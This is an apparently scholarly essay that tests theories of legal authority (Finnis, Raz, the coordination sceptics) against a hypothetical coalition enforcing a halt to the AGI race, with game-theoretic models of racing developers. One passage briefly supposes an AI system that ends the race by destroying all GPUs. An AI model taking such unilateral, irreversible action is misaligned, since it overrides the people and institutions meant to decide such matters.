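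Many political theories hold that rulers need a title to rule, as the seller of a house needs a title to the house. The people must have consented, or handed over an authority they originally held. Finnis thinks this is a lawyer's way of thinking, applied to a time before there was any law. The seventeenth-century cardinal Robert Bellarmine argued that reason requires somebody to govern but doesn't determine who, so authority must first belong to the whole community. Finnis accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. A community needs authority because its members can't all agree, and saying that the community has authority over itself doesn't settle whose decision they should follow.

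Finnis says that all an actor needs at the outset is for people to be likely to follow its decisions, and not a rival's, even though they disagree about what is best. They may comply for poor reasons, such as fear, profit, respect for age or a belief that God chose the ruler. He quotes Sir John Fortescue, a fifteenth-century English judge who wrote that among nearly all peoples, kingdoms had begun in usurpation. Fortescue thought such governments could still have real authority, because people's need for government gave authority to whoever filled the post. On this view, successful revolutionaries can acquire the right to rule even if nobody authorised the revolution.

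Finnis holds that a ruler's effectiveness matters only together with the moral premise that the community needs somebody to coordinate it for the common good, because a fact by itself never gives anyone a reason to do anything. If a ruler uses his position for thoroughly unreasonable schemes, that premise no longer supports him. Finnis adds that where a community already has rules about who holds authority, its members should normally obey whoever those rules designate and refuse anyone else. As a rule of thumb, he says, a decision has authority when reasonable people who have the common good in view would think they ought to consent to it, whether or not they have.

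If both companies and everyone else obey the coalition, and the halt is for the common good, Finnis's principle seems to give the coalition a presumptive right to command, even before it has produced a treaty. That would be so even though nobody elected the coalition, and even if the companies obey only because they fear another power cut.

### Raz's reply

Finnis was answering Raz's earlier claim that people's moral reasons to keep a river clean come entirely from the fact that others are cooperating. On this view, it makes no difference whether they cooperate because of a law, a campaign or a habit. By the time he replied, Raz accepted that a new law can create an obligation, as it does for the visitor with the barbecue, and he praised Finnis's river as a good example. They still disagreed about how far the obligation extends.

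Raz objects that Finnis, in treating the law as a seamless web, assumes what he has to prove. Courts and legislatures do not permit people to pick and choose among the laws, but this prohibition binds people only if they already have an obligation to do what courts and legislatures say, which is the point in dispute. One could try to avoid this circularity by arguing that the legal system would collapse if people picked and chose. Raz points out that Finnis does not argue this, and Raz doubts that it is true.

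I think the charge is fair against the metaphor but less damaging to the farmer.

He says that he must comply because others accept burdens for his benefit and it would be unfair to take the benefit and refuse his own share, not because the law is a web. The argument depends on whether fairness can create such a duty. Raz doubts that it can when people never asked for the benefits or had no choice about receiving them. He adds that many breaches of the law are not unfair, because they harm nobody and do not hinder any public good.

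Raz also considers the river scheme ten years later. If it has become established practice, the farmer has reason to keep to it. If everyone has forgotten it, his compliance does nothing for the fish. The law is the same in both cases, so Raz concludes that the farmer's reason comes from the practice and not from the law. This is convincing for a scheme that never needs to change. But a limit on training runs would need regular revision as chips and algorithms improved, and the companies could not work out next year's limit from past practice. Somebody would have to keep setting it, which favours Finnis, though only on this subject.

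A general duty to obey also protects people from error less than it might seem. It may lead a farmer who is wrong about pollution to do the right thing, but it also applies when the legislature is wrong. Raz says that the mistreatment of pensioners or the mentally ill may then cancel out the gain from clean rivers. He mainly objects that Finnis explains how law can coordinate people but doesn't show that this requires everyone to obey every law. A river can stay clean, for example, even if the farmer ignores the rules on hedges.

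Finnis later replied that Raz overlooks the presumptive duty that lies between a slight reason to obey and an unqualified moral duty to do exactly what the law requires. This reply makes Finnis's conclusion easier to defend, but it does not show that the presumption covers every law. In another defence of his view, he said critics had missed its main benefit, which is that law lets people coordinate for the common good while pursuing their own purposes, without making them all work on one national project.

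Duke (2013) thinks Finnis could have made a better case. Finnis tends to treat the common good as instrumental, a set of conditions that helps people achieve their own aims. Duke argues that this leaves him open to Raz's objections, because some laws make no moral difference and people can often solve coordination problems without government. A stronger version would hold that the good of the community is part of each member's own good, as a friendship is part of the good of each friend. Duke thinks Raz has no adequate answer to that version, but admits it is more contentious. Finnis later came to think his 1980 book had put too much weight on the instrumental idea.

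### A legal system and an actor with one order

Suppose one of the two companies thinks the halt is a mistake because it believes its system is safe and would cure diseases. Like the farmer, it loses from a policy it rejects, but the coalition has not given it benefits like his crop prices and enforceable contracts. As a rough illustration, suppose the farmer loses 5 a year from the anti-pollution law and 10 from obeying all the other laws, but gains 30 from other people's obedience to those other laws. The system as a whole leaves him 15 better off. If the company loses 5 from the halt, and is right that the halt brings no benefit, it has no gain to offset its loss. Finnis would not reduce fairness to a sum like this, but his farmer must have received something from others before he can owe them a fair return.

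The coalition could answer that the company benefits from its rival's restraint. This answer works for a company that fears its rival's system, and it makes the two companies' burdens reciprocal. It works less well for a company that fears nobody's system, and whether fairness gives that company a reason to stop is a separate question. In one respect, though, the company's position is weaker than the farmer's. Raz found it hard to believe that anyone may be indifferent to people who do not benefit him, and a company whose work may kill strangers can hardly claim that it had no reason to consider their concerns until the coalition issued an order.

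The coalition could rely on the web of benefits that national law already provides. If both countries' legislatures enacted its limit, each company would be in the farmer's position, since it already relies on its own country's courts, patents and police. But the company would then owe its duty to its own state, and the coalition that designed the rule would still need another argument to bind the two governments. The coalition would have one advantage over any national legislature, because its limit would apply everywhere. The farmer's complaint about foreign competitors, which AI developers would also make about a law in only one country, would then lose its force.

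General salience is harder for the coalition to claim. It gave the companies until Friday and cut off one site's power before anyone could appeal. It has no record of deciding like cases alike, and the companies cannot know whether next month's limit will follow from a published rule or from a quarrel between its members. It may stand out as the only actor able to stop everyone, but that makes it salient for only one problem. Finnis also holds that rulers are bound by their own rules, so a coalition that kept training larger models than it allowed others to train would have a poor claim to the status he gives to law.

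The principle about effectiveness transfers better, but not to every race-ending actor. An AI system that burned all the GPUs and then fell silent would prevent a great deal, but it would leave nobody a decision to follow about what to build next. An actor that sets limits and gets people to keep to them comes closer to fitting the principle. Finnis adds that even a regime that most people obey from fear needs a more willing group of supporters, including most of its officials. For the coalition, those would be the inspectors, regulators and some of the companies' own engineers.

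Successful revolutionaries remove the old government, so their subjects no longer have to choose between two sets of rulers. The coalition leaves both governments in office, which weakens the comparison. Under Finnis's first qualification, a company should normally follow the authority that its constitution recognises, so if its government tells it to ignore the coalition, that qualification counts against the coalition. Finnis has also written that it would be premature to presume that international bodies with compulsory powers have rightful authority over states whose government is broadly just. A coalition that orders such a state to close its data centres claims nearly the same kind of authority.

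Finnis's case against relying on unanimity may also be weaker here. He dismisses unanimity because a whole political community has too many members with too many concerns, but the race might involve only a few developers and governments, and a few parties can sometimes agree where millions could not. They would still need something to hold them to the agreement when circumstances changed, so Finnis's argument shows that a lasting halt needs some authority. That authority could be a treaty body that the parties set up themselves.

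If no such body exists and the coalition acts first, it has a provisional claim to authority under Finnis's theory, which depends on what it does next. He observes that rulers who come to power without authorisation very often begin by making rules about who will hold authority in future. The coalition could do the same on Monday by publishing how it will revise the limit, who will hear appeals, and when it will hand its powers to a body in which both governments have a say.

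## The sceptics: coordination needs no authority

Raz and Finnis disagree about how far authority reaches, but both think an order can bind people because it gets them to act together. Sceptics accept that orders often do this, but deny that an order has to be binding to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some anarchists go further and hold that authority is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the problems that are supposed to justify it.

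### Driving on the left

Suppose a country plans to switch from driving on the right to driving on the left at five o'clock one Sunday morning. Parliament passes a law, and radio stations repeat the date for weeks. On Sunday a driver who has heard the announcements keeps left, because otherwise she would collide head-on with a lorry.

Let *q* be the probability that an oncoming driver keeps left. If matching the other driver is worth 1 and failing to match is worth 0, the expected value to a driver is *q* for keeping left and 1 − *q* for keeping right, so keeping left is better whenever *q* is above one half. The law was very useful because it raised *q* from almost 0 to almost 1. But once *q* is close to 1, she has all the reason she needs to keep left, and a duty to obey Parliament would not change what she should do.

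The police make little difference either. Lewis notes that American drivers have a second incentive to keep right, because the highway patrol will punish them if they don't. But if he expected everyone else to be on the left, he says, "I would be there too, highway patrol or no highway patrol" (quoted in Crowe 2019, *Coercion and the Prima Facie Duty to Obey the Law*).

Now suppose Parliament publicises a catch limit for the two fishermen on the lake just as widely. A large enough fine or a guilty enough conscience would keep them to it, but the announcement alone would not.

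For the sceptics, the road and lake examples together suggest that authority is unnecessary both in coordination problems, in the narrow sense, and in prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, people follow a salient solution for their own reasons, so they need no duty to obey. In a prisoner's dilemma, a salient solution is not enough to keep people to it, so sanctions or a change of motive must do so instead.

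The law professor Richard McAdams argues in *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, that economists explain compliance by deterrence and sociologists by legitimacy, but that law also works by helping people coordinate and by giving them new information. If he is right, the two AI companies could both stop on Friday even if neither feared the coalition or believed it had a right to command them.

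### From Gans to Green

In *The Normativity of Law and Its Co-ordinative Function* (1981), the philosopher Chaim Gans puts forward an early version of the view that the sceptics attack. He starts from the fact that we regard legal rules as binding, not just as descriptions of what people regularly do. Philosophers had commonly explained this by appeal to morality or sanctions, or had treated "legal duty" as a technical term. Gans tries to explain it by the law's role in coordination. His cases are not pure coordination problems like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and he allows for thresholds like the one in Raz's barbecue example. He relies on Lewis's account of salience to explain why people settle on one solution.

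Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on social norms Gans had used, replied to him in the same symposium. Gans held that people coordinate for the sake of some further cooperative goal. Ullmann-Margalit had offered the counterexample of party guests who want to dress alike so that nobody is embarrassed, where matching seems to be an end in itself. Gans answered that avoiding embarrassment is the further goal. Ullmann-Margalit (1981), in *Is Law a Co-ordinative Authority?*, agreed that coordination ordinarily has a further purpose, often a collective one, but denied that sparing people embarrassment is a cooperative goal in her restricted sense.

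Halting the AGI race serves a more important purpose than matching dinner jackets, so it would satisfy Gans. But the sceptic can accept this and still deny that coordination needs authority. Drivers also have an important purpose, staying alive, and once they know which side of the road to use, that purpose is enough to keep them there.

Ullmann-Margalit also treats the prisoner's dilemma separately from coordination problems. She says solving it requires a "stabilizing device", something that keeps the players cooperating when each could gain by cheating. The fishermen's fine would be such a device.

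Finnis had said that authority solves coordination problems. The legal philosopher Leslie Green used the distinction against him in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983). In the game theorists' sense of the term, once people have identified a solution, nobody has a motive, selfish or altruistic, to depart from it. Finnis himself cites Green for this point, but replied that the criticism is irrelevant to his own, broader sense.

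That answers the charge that Finnis misused a technical term. But his broader sense of the term covers the lake as well as the road, and the sceptic has a different objection about the lake, that something other than salience has to keep people following the scheme.

In his later book, *The Authority of the State* (1990), Green argues that only the consent of the governed could justify the authority that states claim. He denies that there is a general obligation to obey the law, but he is not an anarchist. He defends civility, a willingness to tolerate some imperfection in institutions. Out of civility, a company might put up with a badly designed limit on training runs for a year without accepting that the coalition had any right to impose it.

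### Obeying a directive or taking it into account

Even if an order is useful, people might use it without obeying it. Hurd, in *Challenging Authority* (1991), distinguishes three things a speaker may be doing when she tells somebody to act:

- A forecaster who advises people to take umbrellas gives them evidence that it will rain. The rain is their reason to take one, and it would have been a reason even if she had said nothing.
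- Someone who asks a friend for help gives her a new reason to help, which the friend may weigh against her other reasons.
- A mother who orders her son to take an umbrella means to settle the matter. He is supposed to take it because she said so, and to stop acting on his reasons for leaving it at home.

Hurd imagines a driver at a red light at two in the morning, on an empty road with perfect visibility. Most of us would wait, as if we had been ordered to. Hurd thinks this idea of an order is incoherent, because reason requires people to act on the balance of reasons as they see it, and an order may require them to act against that balance. She concludes that if laws have any authority, it is the kind that good advice has.

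This works badly for the road. A forecast is evidence of rain that would have fallen anyway, but the law could not have been evidence of an existing reason to keep left, because the driver had none before Parliament acted. In his exchange with Raz, the legal philosopher Donald Regan distinguishes intrinsic reasons, which are facts that matter in themselves, from indicative reasons, which are facts that show that something else matters. He generally treats directives as indicative. Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"*, accepts that in coordination a directive may do more than indicate, because it can make a solution salient. But he thinks the directive then matters only because of what it causes. If a false rumour had convinced everybody that the rule was now to keep left, drivers would have had just as good a reason to keep left, but no duty to obey.

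In Crowe's example, the legal limit on Thomas Street is 50 km/h, and signs along the road display it, but almost everyone drives at 70. Assuming that 70 is not clearly unsafe there, Crowe thinks a driver may do best to keep up with the traffic, since it is generally safer to match other cars. A law that fails to become salient therefore seems to lose its force.

A defender of authority could reply that the driver still has a duty to drive at 50, but that her duty not to cause a crash outweighs it. Thomas Street at two in the morning would be a better test, because there is no traffic to match. Coordination then gives her no reason to choose 50 over 70, so any duty to slow down must have another source. Some people will feel that she has such a duty, as they do at Hurd's red light, but that feeling is what the two sides are trying to explain.

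Raz gave a new answer in *Facing Up* (1989), which Regan reports. People are in a coordination problem, as game theorists define it, only if each knows the situation, wants to coordinate, and knows that the others know and want this too. Finding out that they are in one is therefore itself a coordination problem. Raz suggests that governments help with this as well as with choosing a solution. Two AI companies might each privately want a halt without knowing that the other does. The coalition's public order, and the replies to it, could show them that they have a common problem.

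Regan fully agrees with Raz on this, but denies that it makes directives matter in themselves. He points out that Raz also allows people to ignore a practice that a government tries to start if the practice does not catch on. If the order itself were the reason to comply, it is hard to see why its failure should matter so much. Raz could consistently reply that an order has authority only where it has a real prospect of working, but Regan could still say that this prospect is the whole reason to comply.

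Regan also asks what happens when an authority makes a clear mistake. Raz leaves open whether such a mistake puts a directive outside the authority's jurisdiction. Regan replies that we do not normally think a judge loses jurisdiction by judging badly. So if directives are reasons in themselves, a clearly mistaken one should still be a reason. Regan's own view has less trouble with this case, because a misprinted limit on training runs is no evidence of what the limit ought to be, and if everyone has spotted the misprint, nobody expects the others to follow it.

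### The wrong kind of reason

Stephen Darwall raises a different objection to Raz's theory. He supposes that he would provide better for his retirement if he followed a financial expert's directives instead of making his own choices. This seems to satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis, but the expert has no right to his obedience. He might be foolish to buy a boat with the money, but the expert could not complain that he had disobeyed her.

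Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason. A man who would sleep better if he believed his house was insured has a reason to want that belief, but this is not evidence that the house is insured. Similarly, Darwall thinks the benefit of treating someone as an authority is a reason to do so, but does not show that she has authority. He agrees with Raz that genuine directives pre-empt other reasons, but he explains this by accountability. Someone with authority can legitimately demand compliance, and those under it are answerable if they refuse.

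*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) reconstructs Raz's reply, which is that the financial expert does not meet the normal justification thesis after all. She knows more about pension funds than Darwall does, but once she has named a fund and he believes her, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so he gains nothing by treating her instruction as binding. Raz says this reasoning applies where the only ground for thinking an instruction correct is that it represents an expert's opinion. It does not apply to coordination, or to rules that fix a vague boundary. Left became the correct side of the road only when Parliament chose it, whereas the expert's fund was already the best one when she named it.

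This difference is real and explains why drivers need somebody to choose, but it does not explain why they owe anyone obedience afterwards. By Sunday morning the driver knows as well as any member of Parliament that the traffic will be on the left, and she can act on that knowledge just as Darwall can act on his belief about the fund. If she drives on the right anyway, the oncoming drivers have the strongest complaint against her.

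The same applies to the halt. If one company secretly restarts its training runs, it may wrong its rival, which stopped because it expected the company to do the same, and it may wrong everyone the work endangers. To show that the company must also answer to the coalition, a defender of the coalition's authority would need to explain why the coalition has the right to make demands on behalf of those people. It does not seem enough that the coalition was the first to find a way into the data centres' power supply.

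### When people are tempted to recalculate

The companies in the halt may wonder whether to restart each time they hear a rumour of cheating, whereas drivers rarely think about switching sides of the road. Raz's pre-emption thesis is therefore most likely to apply to the companies' situation.

Take the conditional racer from before, which should halt if *p*, the probability that its rival halts, is above one half. Suppose that after a rumour a rival that recalculates has only a 0.3 chance of keeping to the halt, while a rival that treats the order as binding is certain to keep to it. Let *r* be the probability that the rival treats it as binding. Then:

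*p* = *r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.7*r*

So *p* is above one half when *r* is above about 0.29. A chance of about three in ten that its rival respects the coalition is enough to make halting the better choice for the company. Without that chance, the halt would collapse.

So it can matter a great deal whether people treat an order as binding, and the sceptic is wrong to infer from the road example that it never does. But *r* measures what the company expects its rival to do. It would be the same if the rival were mistaken about the coalition's authority, or if the rival's managers had promised their staff not to restart. The calculation shows the value of de facto authority, and of firm resolutions generally. To show that the coalition's authority is legitimate, a defender needs a further reason to think the company ought to obey.

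Regan makes a similar objection about consent. Raz holds that consent can create an obligation to obey, and Regan thinks it is circular to argue for this by saying it would be good if consent had that effect. The coalition's defender faces the same difficulty. It might be very good if the order bound both companies, but that does not make it binding.

Raz could answer that the normal justification thesis supplies the missing step, because the company does better by its own reasons if it accepts the order as binding. That will satisfy someone who already accepts the thesis, but not Darwall, who questions whether such a benefit can ground authority. Calculating that the benefit is larger does not answer his question.

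### Unstable preferences

Finnis rejects the dilemma's premise that real people have the kind of preferences game theory assumes. In the model, each player ranks every outcome on one consistent scale. A driver who prefers driving on the same side as everyone else to crashing therefore has no temptation to deviate, and deviating would be unintelligible rather than wrong. Finnis says that real people compare options in several respects at once, and an option that is better in one respect may be worse in another.

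A manager at one of the companies might compare three options in June. Keeping to the limit is best for safety, restarting in secret is best for revenue, and applying for an exemption is best for morale, since the engineers are bored. The manager has no common unit for comparing these benefits, so he may give safety the most weight in June and revenue the most in September, after a bad quarter. Finnis concludes that people can always defect, even when they would benefit from cooperating and everyone has identified the solution.

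That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a salient halt would maintain itself. But the manager still needs a reason to keep to the limit in September, and Finnis again proposes fairness, although he also counts it among the goods that unsettle people's rankings. The sceptic can say that this is the change of motive he predicted for the lake. If the manager keeps to the limit because cheating would be unfair to the rival, the need to coordinate has not by itself given the coalition authority over him.

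The coalition's order still has a role, because fairness can require the manager to do his share without settling how large a training run his share allows. Somebody has to pick a figure. Regan could reply that the figure matters only if people follow it, and that if every company ran systems at twice the limit, the manager's fair share would change too, as the safe speed does on Thomas Street. But when the coalition lowers the limit on the first of July, no one has yet begun following the new limit, so the companies have no practice to match. What fairness requires that morning depends on the new figure, provided that the companies can expect one another to adopt it.

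### A presumption in favour of the rule

Crowe proposes a position between the two sides. He denies that law has authority, but thinks there is a weak duty to obey it in a minimally effective and just legal system. He uses "duty" in an unusual sense, to mean that when the law requires an action, this gives a person presumptive reason to believe she ought to do it. It does so because laws in such a system tend to be salient and reasonable ways of pursuing the common good. She can discard the presumption when she learns more, as a driver does when she sees how fast the traffic on Thomas Street is going.

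Even on this closer look, there may be good reason to follow an inefficient rule. Crowe imagines that the council puts traffic lights where they cause delays and make nobody safer. If people in the area usually stop at red lights, a driver should probably stop at these too, since predictable traffic matters more than her lost minute. Likewise, a company may have good reason to keep to a limit on training runs that is somewhat too low if its rivals are keeping to it.

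Crowe also criticises Finnis's claim that groups can act together only through unanimity or authority, arguing that customs and prices often coordinate people better than a central planner could. The point about custom does not refute Finnis, because he counts customary rules as a form of authority. The point about planners is stronger when applied to a coalition that sets one limit for every laboratory, although neither custom nor the price of chips has stopped the race so far.

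Sanctions strengthen Crowe's presumption, because people expect others to follow a rule if breaking it is punished. He warns that sanctions can do the same for bad rules. Heavy enforcement may stop people from adopting a better rule, and may even make it right to comply with the worse one.

His account suits a new actor because it doesn't require anyone to accept the actor's right to rule. But it would give the coalition little to begin with. People's experience of a legal system leads them to presume that its laws are sensible and that others will follow them. The coalition has no record to support those presumptions. Its reach might persuade the companies that its limit will be salient, but they have hardly any evidence that the limit will be reasonable.

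The presumption also disappears when the facts are known. If the company has reliable evidence that its rival has stopped and that the limit is sensible, then on Crowe's theory it should halt for those reasons, and the coalition's say-so adds nothing. This is less than the argument from coordination was meant to establish, though it may be enough for someone who cares only whether the companies stop.

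### What a defender of the coalition must show

These replies don't defeat the objection from the road. When everyone has sufficient reason to follow a solution once they expect others to, and no one is tempted to deviate, announcing the solution is enough. Raz is right that governments help people see that they have a common problem, but that makes the announcement more useful without making it binding.

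The objection from the lake is weaker. People may hold back because they accept that they ought to keep to a limit a suitable body has set, and accepting this would itself change their motives. Authority would then make a difference to how they act. But the argument for authority would have to rest on fairness, or on some other reason the parties have for restraint, as well as on the benefits of acting together.

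A defender must therefore show that the companies in the AGI race would need more than the date and the limit, because their trust in each other is fragile or cheating remains attractive. The defender must also show that the companies would have good reason to keep to the halt even where the coalition could not punish them, as at the hidden site.

Finally, the company's duty has to depend on the coalition's decision. Finnis starts from the principle that a means to a morally obligatory goal is itself obligatory, unless another means would serve at least as well. If the two companies could agree on a limit by telephone and would keep to it as reliably as to one set by the coalition, they would have reason to halt, but no reason yet to let the coalition set the limit.

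## Is the AGI race a coordination problem?

The sceptics' objection to a race depends on whether an announcement could stop it or only a penalty could. Which is true of the AGI race depends on what each developer expects from racing and from halting, and therefore on how dangerous it thinks the work is. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### One race, four games

Two equally capable developers each choose whether to race or halt. Each values winning safely at 100, a joint halt at 50, a safe win by its rival at 20, and a disaster at 0. The risk of disaster is *q* if only one developer races and *r* if both do. The risk is higher when both race, because a developer with a rival close behind takes less care.

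If one developer races and the other halts, the one that races has an expected payoff of 100(1 − *q*) and the one that halts has 20(1 − *q*). If both race, each is equally likely to win, so a safe finish is worth 60 on average to each, and each has an expected payoff of 60(1 − *r*). The table shows one developer's expected payoffs at four levels of risk.

| Risks | Races alone | Halts alone | Both race | Both halt | What the developer does |
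|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.02, *r* = 0.05 | 98 | 19.6 | 57 | 50 | Races, and prefers a general race to a general halt |
| *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.3 | 90 | 18 | 42 | 50 | Races whatever the other does, but would prefer a general halt |
| *q* = 0.6, *r* = 0.7 | 40 | 8 | 18 | 50 | Halts if it expects the other to halt, and otherwise races |
| *q* = 0.6, *r* = 0.9 | 40 | 8 | 6 | 50 | Halts whatever the other does |

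At the lowest risks, each developer expects 57 from the race and 50 from the halt, so an actor that stopped them would leave both worse off by their own estimates. The actor might still be right to stop them for the sake of everyone else, whose payoffs the table omits, but it would not be solving a problem that the two developers have.

When *q* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.3, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the fishermen at the lake. Racing beats halting by 24 if the rival races and by 40 if the rival halts. A public order that convinced each developer of the other's restraint would therefore make cheating more tempting. A penalty of just over 40 on racing would be enough to make both halt, but a smaller one might not be. With a penalty of 30, racing is better than halting by 10 if the rival halts but worse by 6 if the rival races, so each developer wants to race only if the other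 halts. Game theorists call this chicken, after drivers who steer at each other and hope the other will swerve. One developer might then halt while its rival accepted the penalty and kept racing.

When *q* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.7, the developers are in an assurance game, and each is a conditional racer. If *p* is the probability that the rival halts, halting is worth 8 + 42*p* and racing is worth 18 + 22*p*, so a developer does better by halting when *p* is above one half. An actor may therefore be able to end the race with just an announcement, if both developers believe it.

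In the last row, racing alongside a rival is so dangerous that a developer does better by letting the rival win (8) than by racing too (6). If both developers see the risk this way, nobody needs to stop them.

With these payoffs, a developer prefers a general halt to a general race once *r* is above one sixth, but it will join a rival's halt only once *q* is above one half. So a developer that puts *q*, the risk of racing alone, at 30%, which most people would find alarming, would still cheat on a halt if it could. The threshold for joining falls as the halt becomes more valuable. If a joint halt were worth 80, perhaps because the developers could keep selling their current systems, the developer would join a rival's halt once *q* was above one fifth.

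Only the assurance game comes close to being a coordination problem in the narrow sense. The prisoner's dilemma is a coordination problem only in Finnis's broad sense. When the risks are lowest, the racers have no coordination problem in either sense.

### When the developers disagree about the risk

Suppose the developers agree on the value of winning and halting but disagree about the danger. Northlab estimates *q* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.3, while Southlab estimates them at 0.6 and 0.7. With these estimates, Northlab faces a prisoner's dilemma and Southlab faces an assurance game, although they are in the same race.

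If Southlab knows Northlab's estimates, it expects Northlab to race, so it races too. By its own estimates, it gets 18 when it could have had 50. Southlab would stop as soon as Northlab did, though an outsider who saw both racing might conclude that neither could resist the prize.

An actor could stop both labs by threatening only Northlab. A penalty of just over 40 would make Northlab halt, and Southlab would halt once it heard about the penalty. If Northlab instead estimated the risks at 0.02 and 0.05, the penalty would have to exceed 48, and Northlab would think the halt had made it worse off.

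More caution from Southlab would not help. If Southlab thought *r* was 0.9, it would halt regardless of what Northlab did, and Northlab would race alone with an expected payoff of 90.

The actor could also try to change Northlab's mind about the danger. If Northlab accepted Southlab's estimates, both would be in an assurance game, and an announcement might be enough to end the race. This is one reason to take seriously Critch's suggestion that a laboratory should show alarming capabilities to outsiders. The true level of risk also matters, because Raz treats reasons as facts. If Southlab is right about the danger, Northlab has the reasons of a conditional racer even while it behaves like a free rider.

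### Would a developer build AGI if nobody else would?

Most formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, teams cannot halt and choose only how careful to be. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

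If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. The teams are in the same position as the fishermen, because each expects a payoff of 0.25 when both could have expected 0.5 by being fully careful. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

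Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general case of two companies that can cooperate or defect. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies that cooperate in this sense may still compete. A company cooperates when doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. They identify five things that help:

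- more confidence that the other company will cooperate
- a larger gain from mutual cooperation
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone
- a smaller gain from defecting alone
- a worse result if both defect.

Their account covers assurance games as well as dilemmas, but the same measure can work in one and fail in the other. Suppose an actor guarantees that a developer which halts alone will share in the winner's technology, raising the payoff for halting alone by 5. In the assurance game, this payoff rises from 8 to 13, and the developer will halt if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that its rival will too, rather than one half. In the dilemma, the guarantee doesn't change the developer's choice, because racing is still better whatever the rival does.

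Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race between states is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. If so, they argue, a rival has reason to attack a state's superintelligence project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

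They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 to that state and 0 to the other. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the intended order clear.) If *p* is the probability that a state's rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so the state should hold back if *p* is more than one ninth. This fits their claim that checks on compliance could be far from perfect.

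That low threshold depends heavily on how little a state gains by racing alone. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out war and domestic tyranny, which Katzke and Futerman think tip the balance against racing, but those risks would have to matter a great deal to lower the threshold from 90% to 11%.

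Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the dilemma, but without relying on a military advantage. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks and may overestimate the benefits of winning. They add that racing by one side makes the other more likely to race. The worked model ignores this effect because each developer treats *p* as beyond its control.

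*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for the risk of disaster above which the race is an assurance game instead. It values the outcome in which nobody builds at 0, winning at *W*, and disaster at −*D*, and it assumes the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. The threshold is then *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

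The worked model puts winning 50 above a halt and disaster 50 below it, so a developer joins a rival's halt only when *q* is above one half. Anyone who thinks human extinction is much worse than winning is good should expect the dilemma to end at a much lower risk. One reader of the post objected that individual leaders may see it differently if they expect superintelligence to cure ageing, because winning could then let them live almost forever.

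The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, though fear of losing is the most common reason people give for racing. But the worse losing would be, the more a developer must trust its rival to halt before halting itself. In the worked assurance game, a developer halts only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to halt. If a rival's safe win were worth 0 instead of 20, that threshold would rise to 60%.

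The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead of the other. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The main variable is the harm from losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both have a fairly good idea of what building the AI requires. Under the paper's formulas, if the harm is below about 1.6, the only stable outcome is that both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the states are twice as uncertain about what building the AI requires, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

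If one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is called subversion. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees racing as its only chance. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, subversion occurs at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6. An actor would then need to restrain only the weaker state.

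The pause in this model is also milder than a lasting halt. Two states that pause still compete, and one of them eventually wins safely. A lasting halt would deny both the prize, so the harm from losing control would have to be greater for them to choose a halt than to choose a pause.

According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust problem in one model that allows for returns on investment before AGI arrives and for beliefs about costs and timing. That approach seems right, because the two camps disagree more about the payoffs than about strategy. They are divided over whether a developer would still build AGI if it knew that nobody else would.

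### When rivals can watch and respond

All of these models treat the race as a single choice, but real developers can change course over years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Each firm can race or "pace", which means advancing no faster than the threshold.

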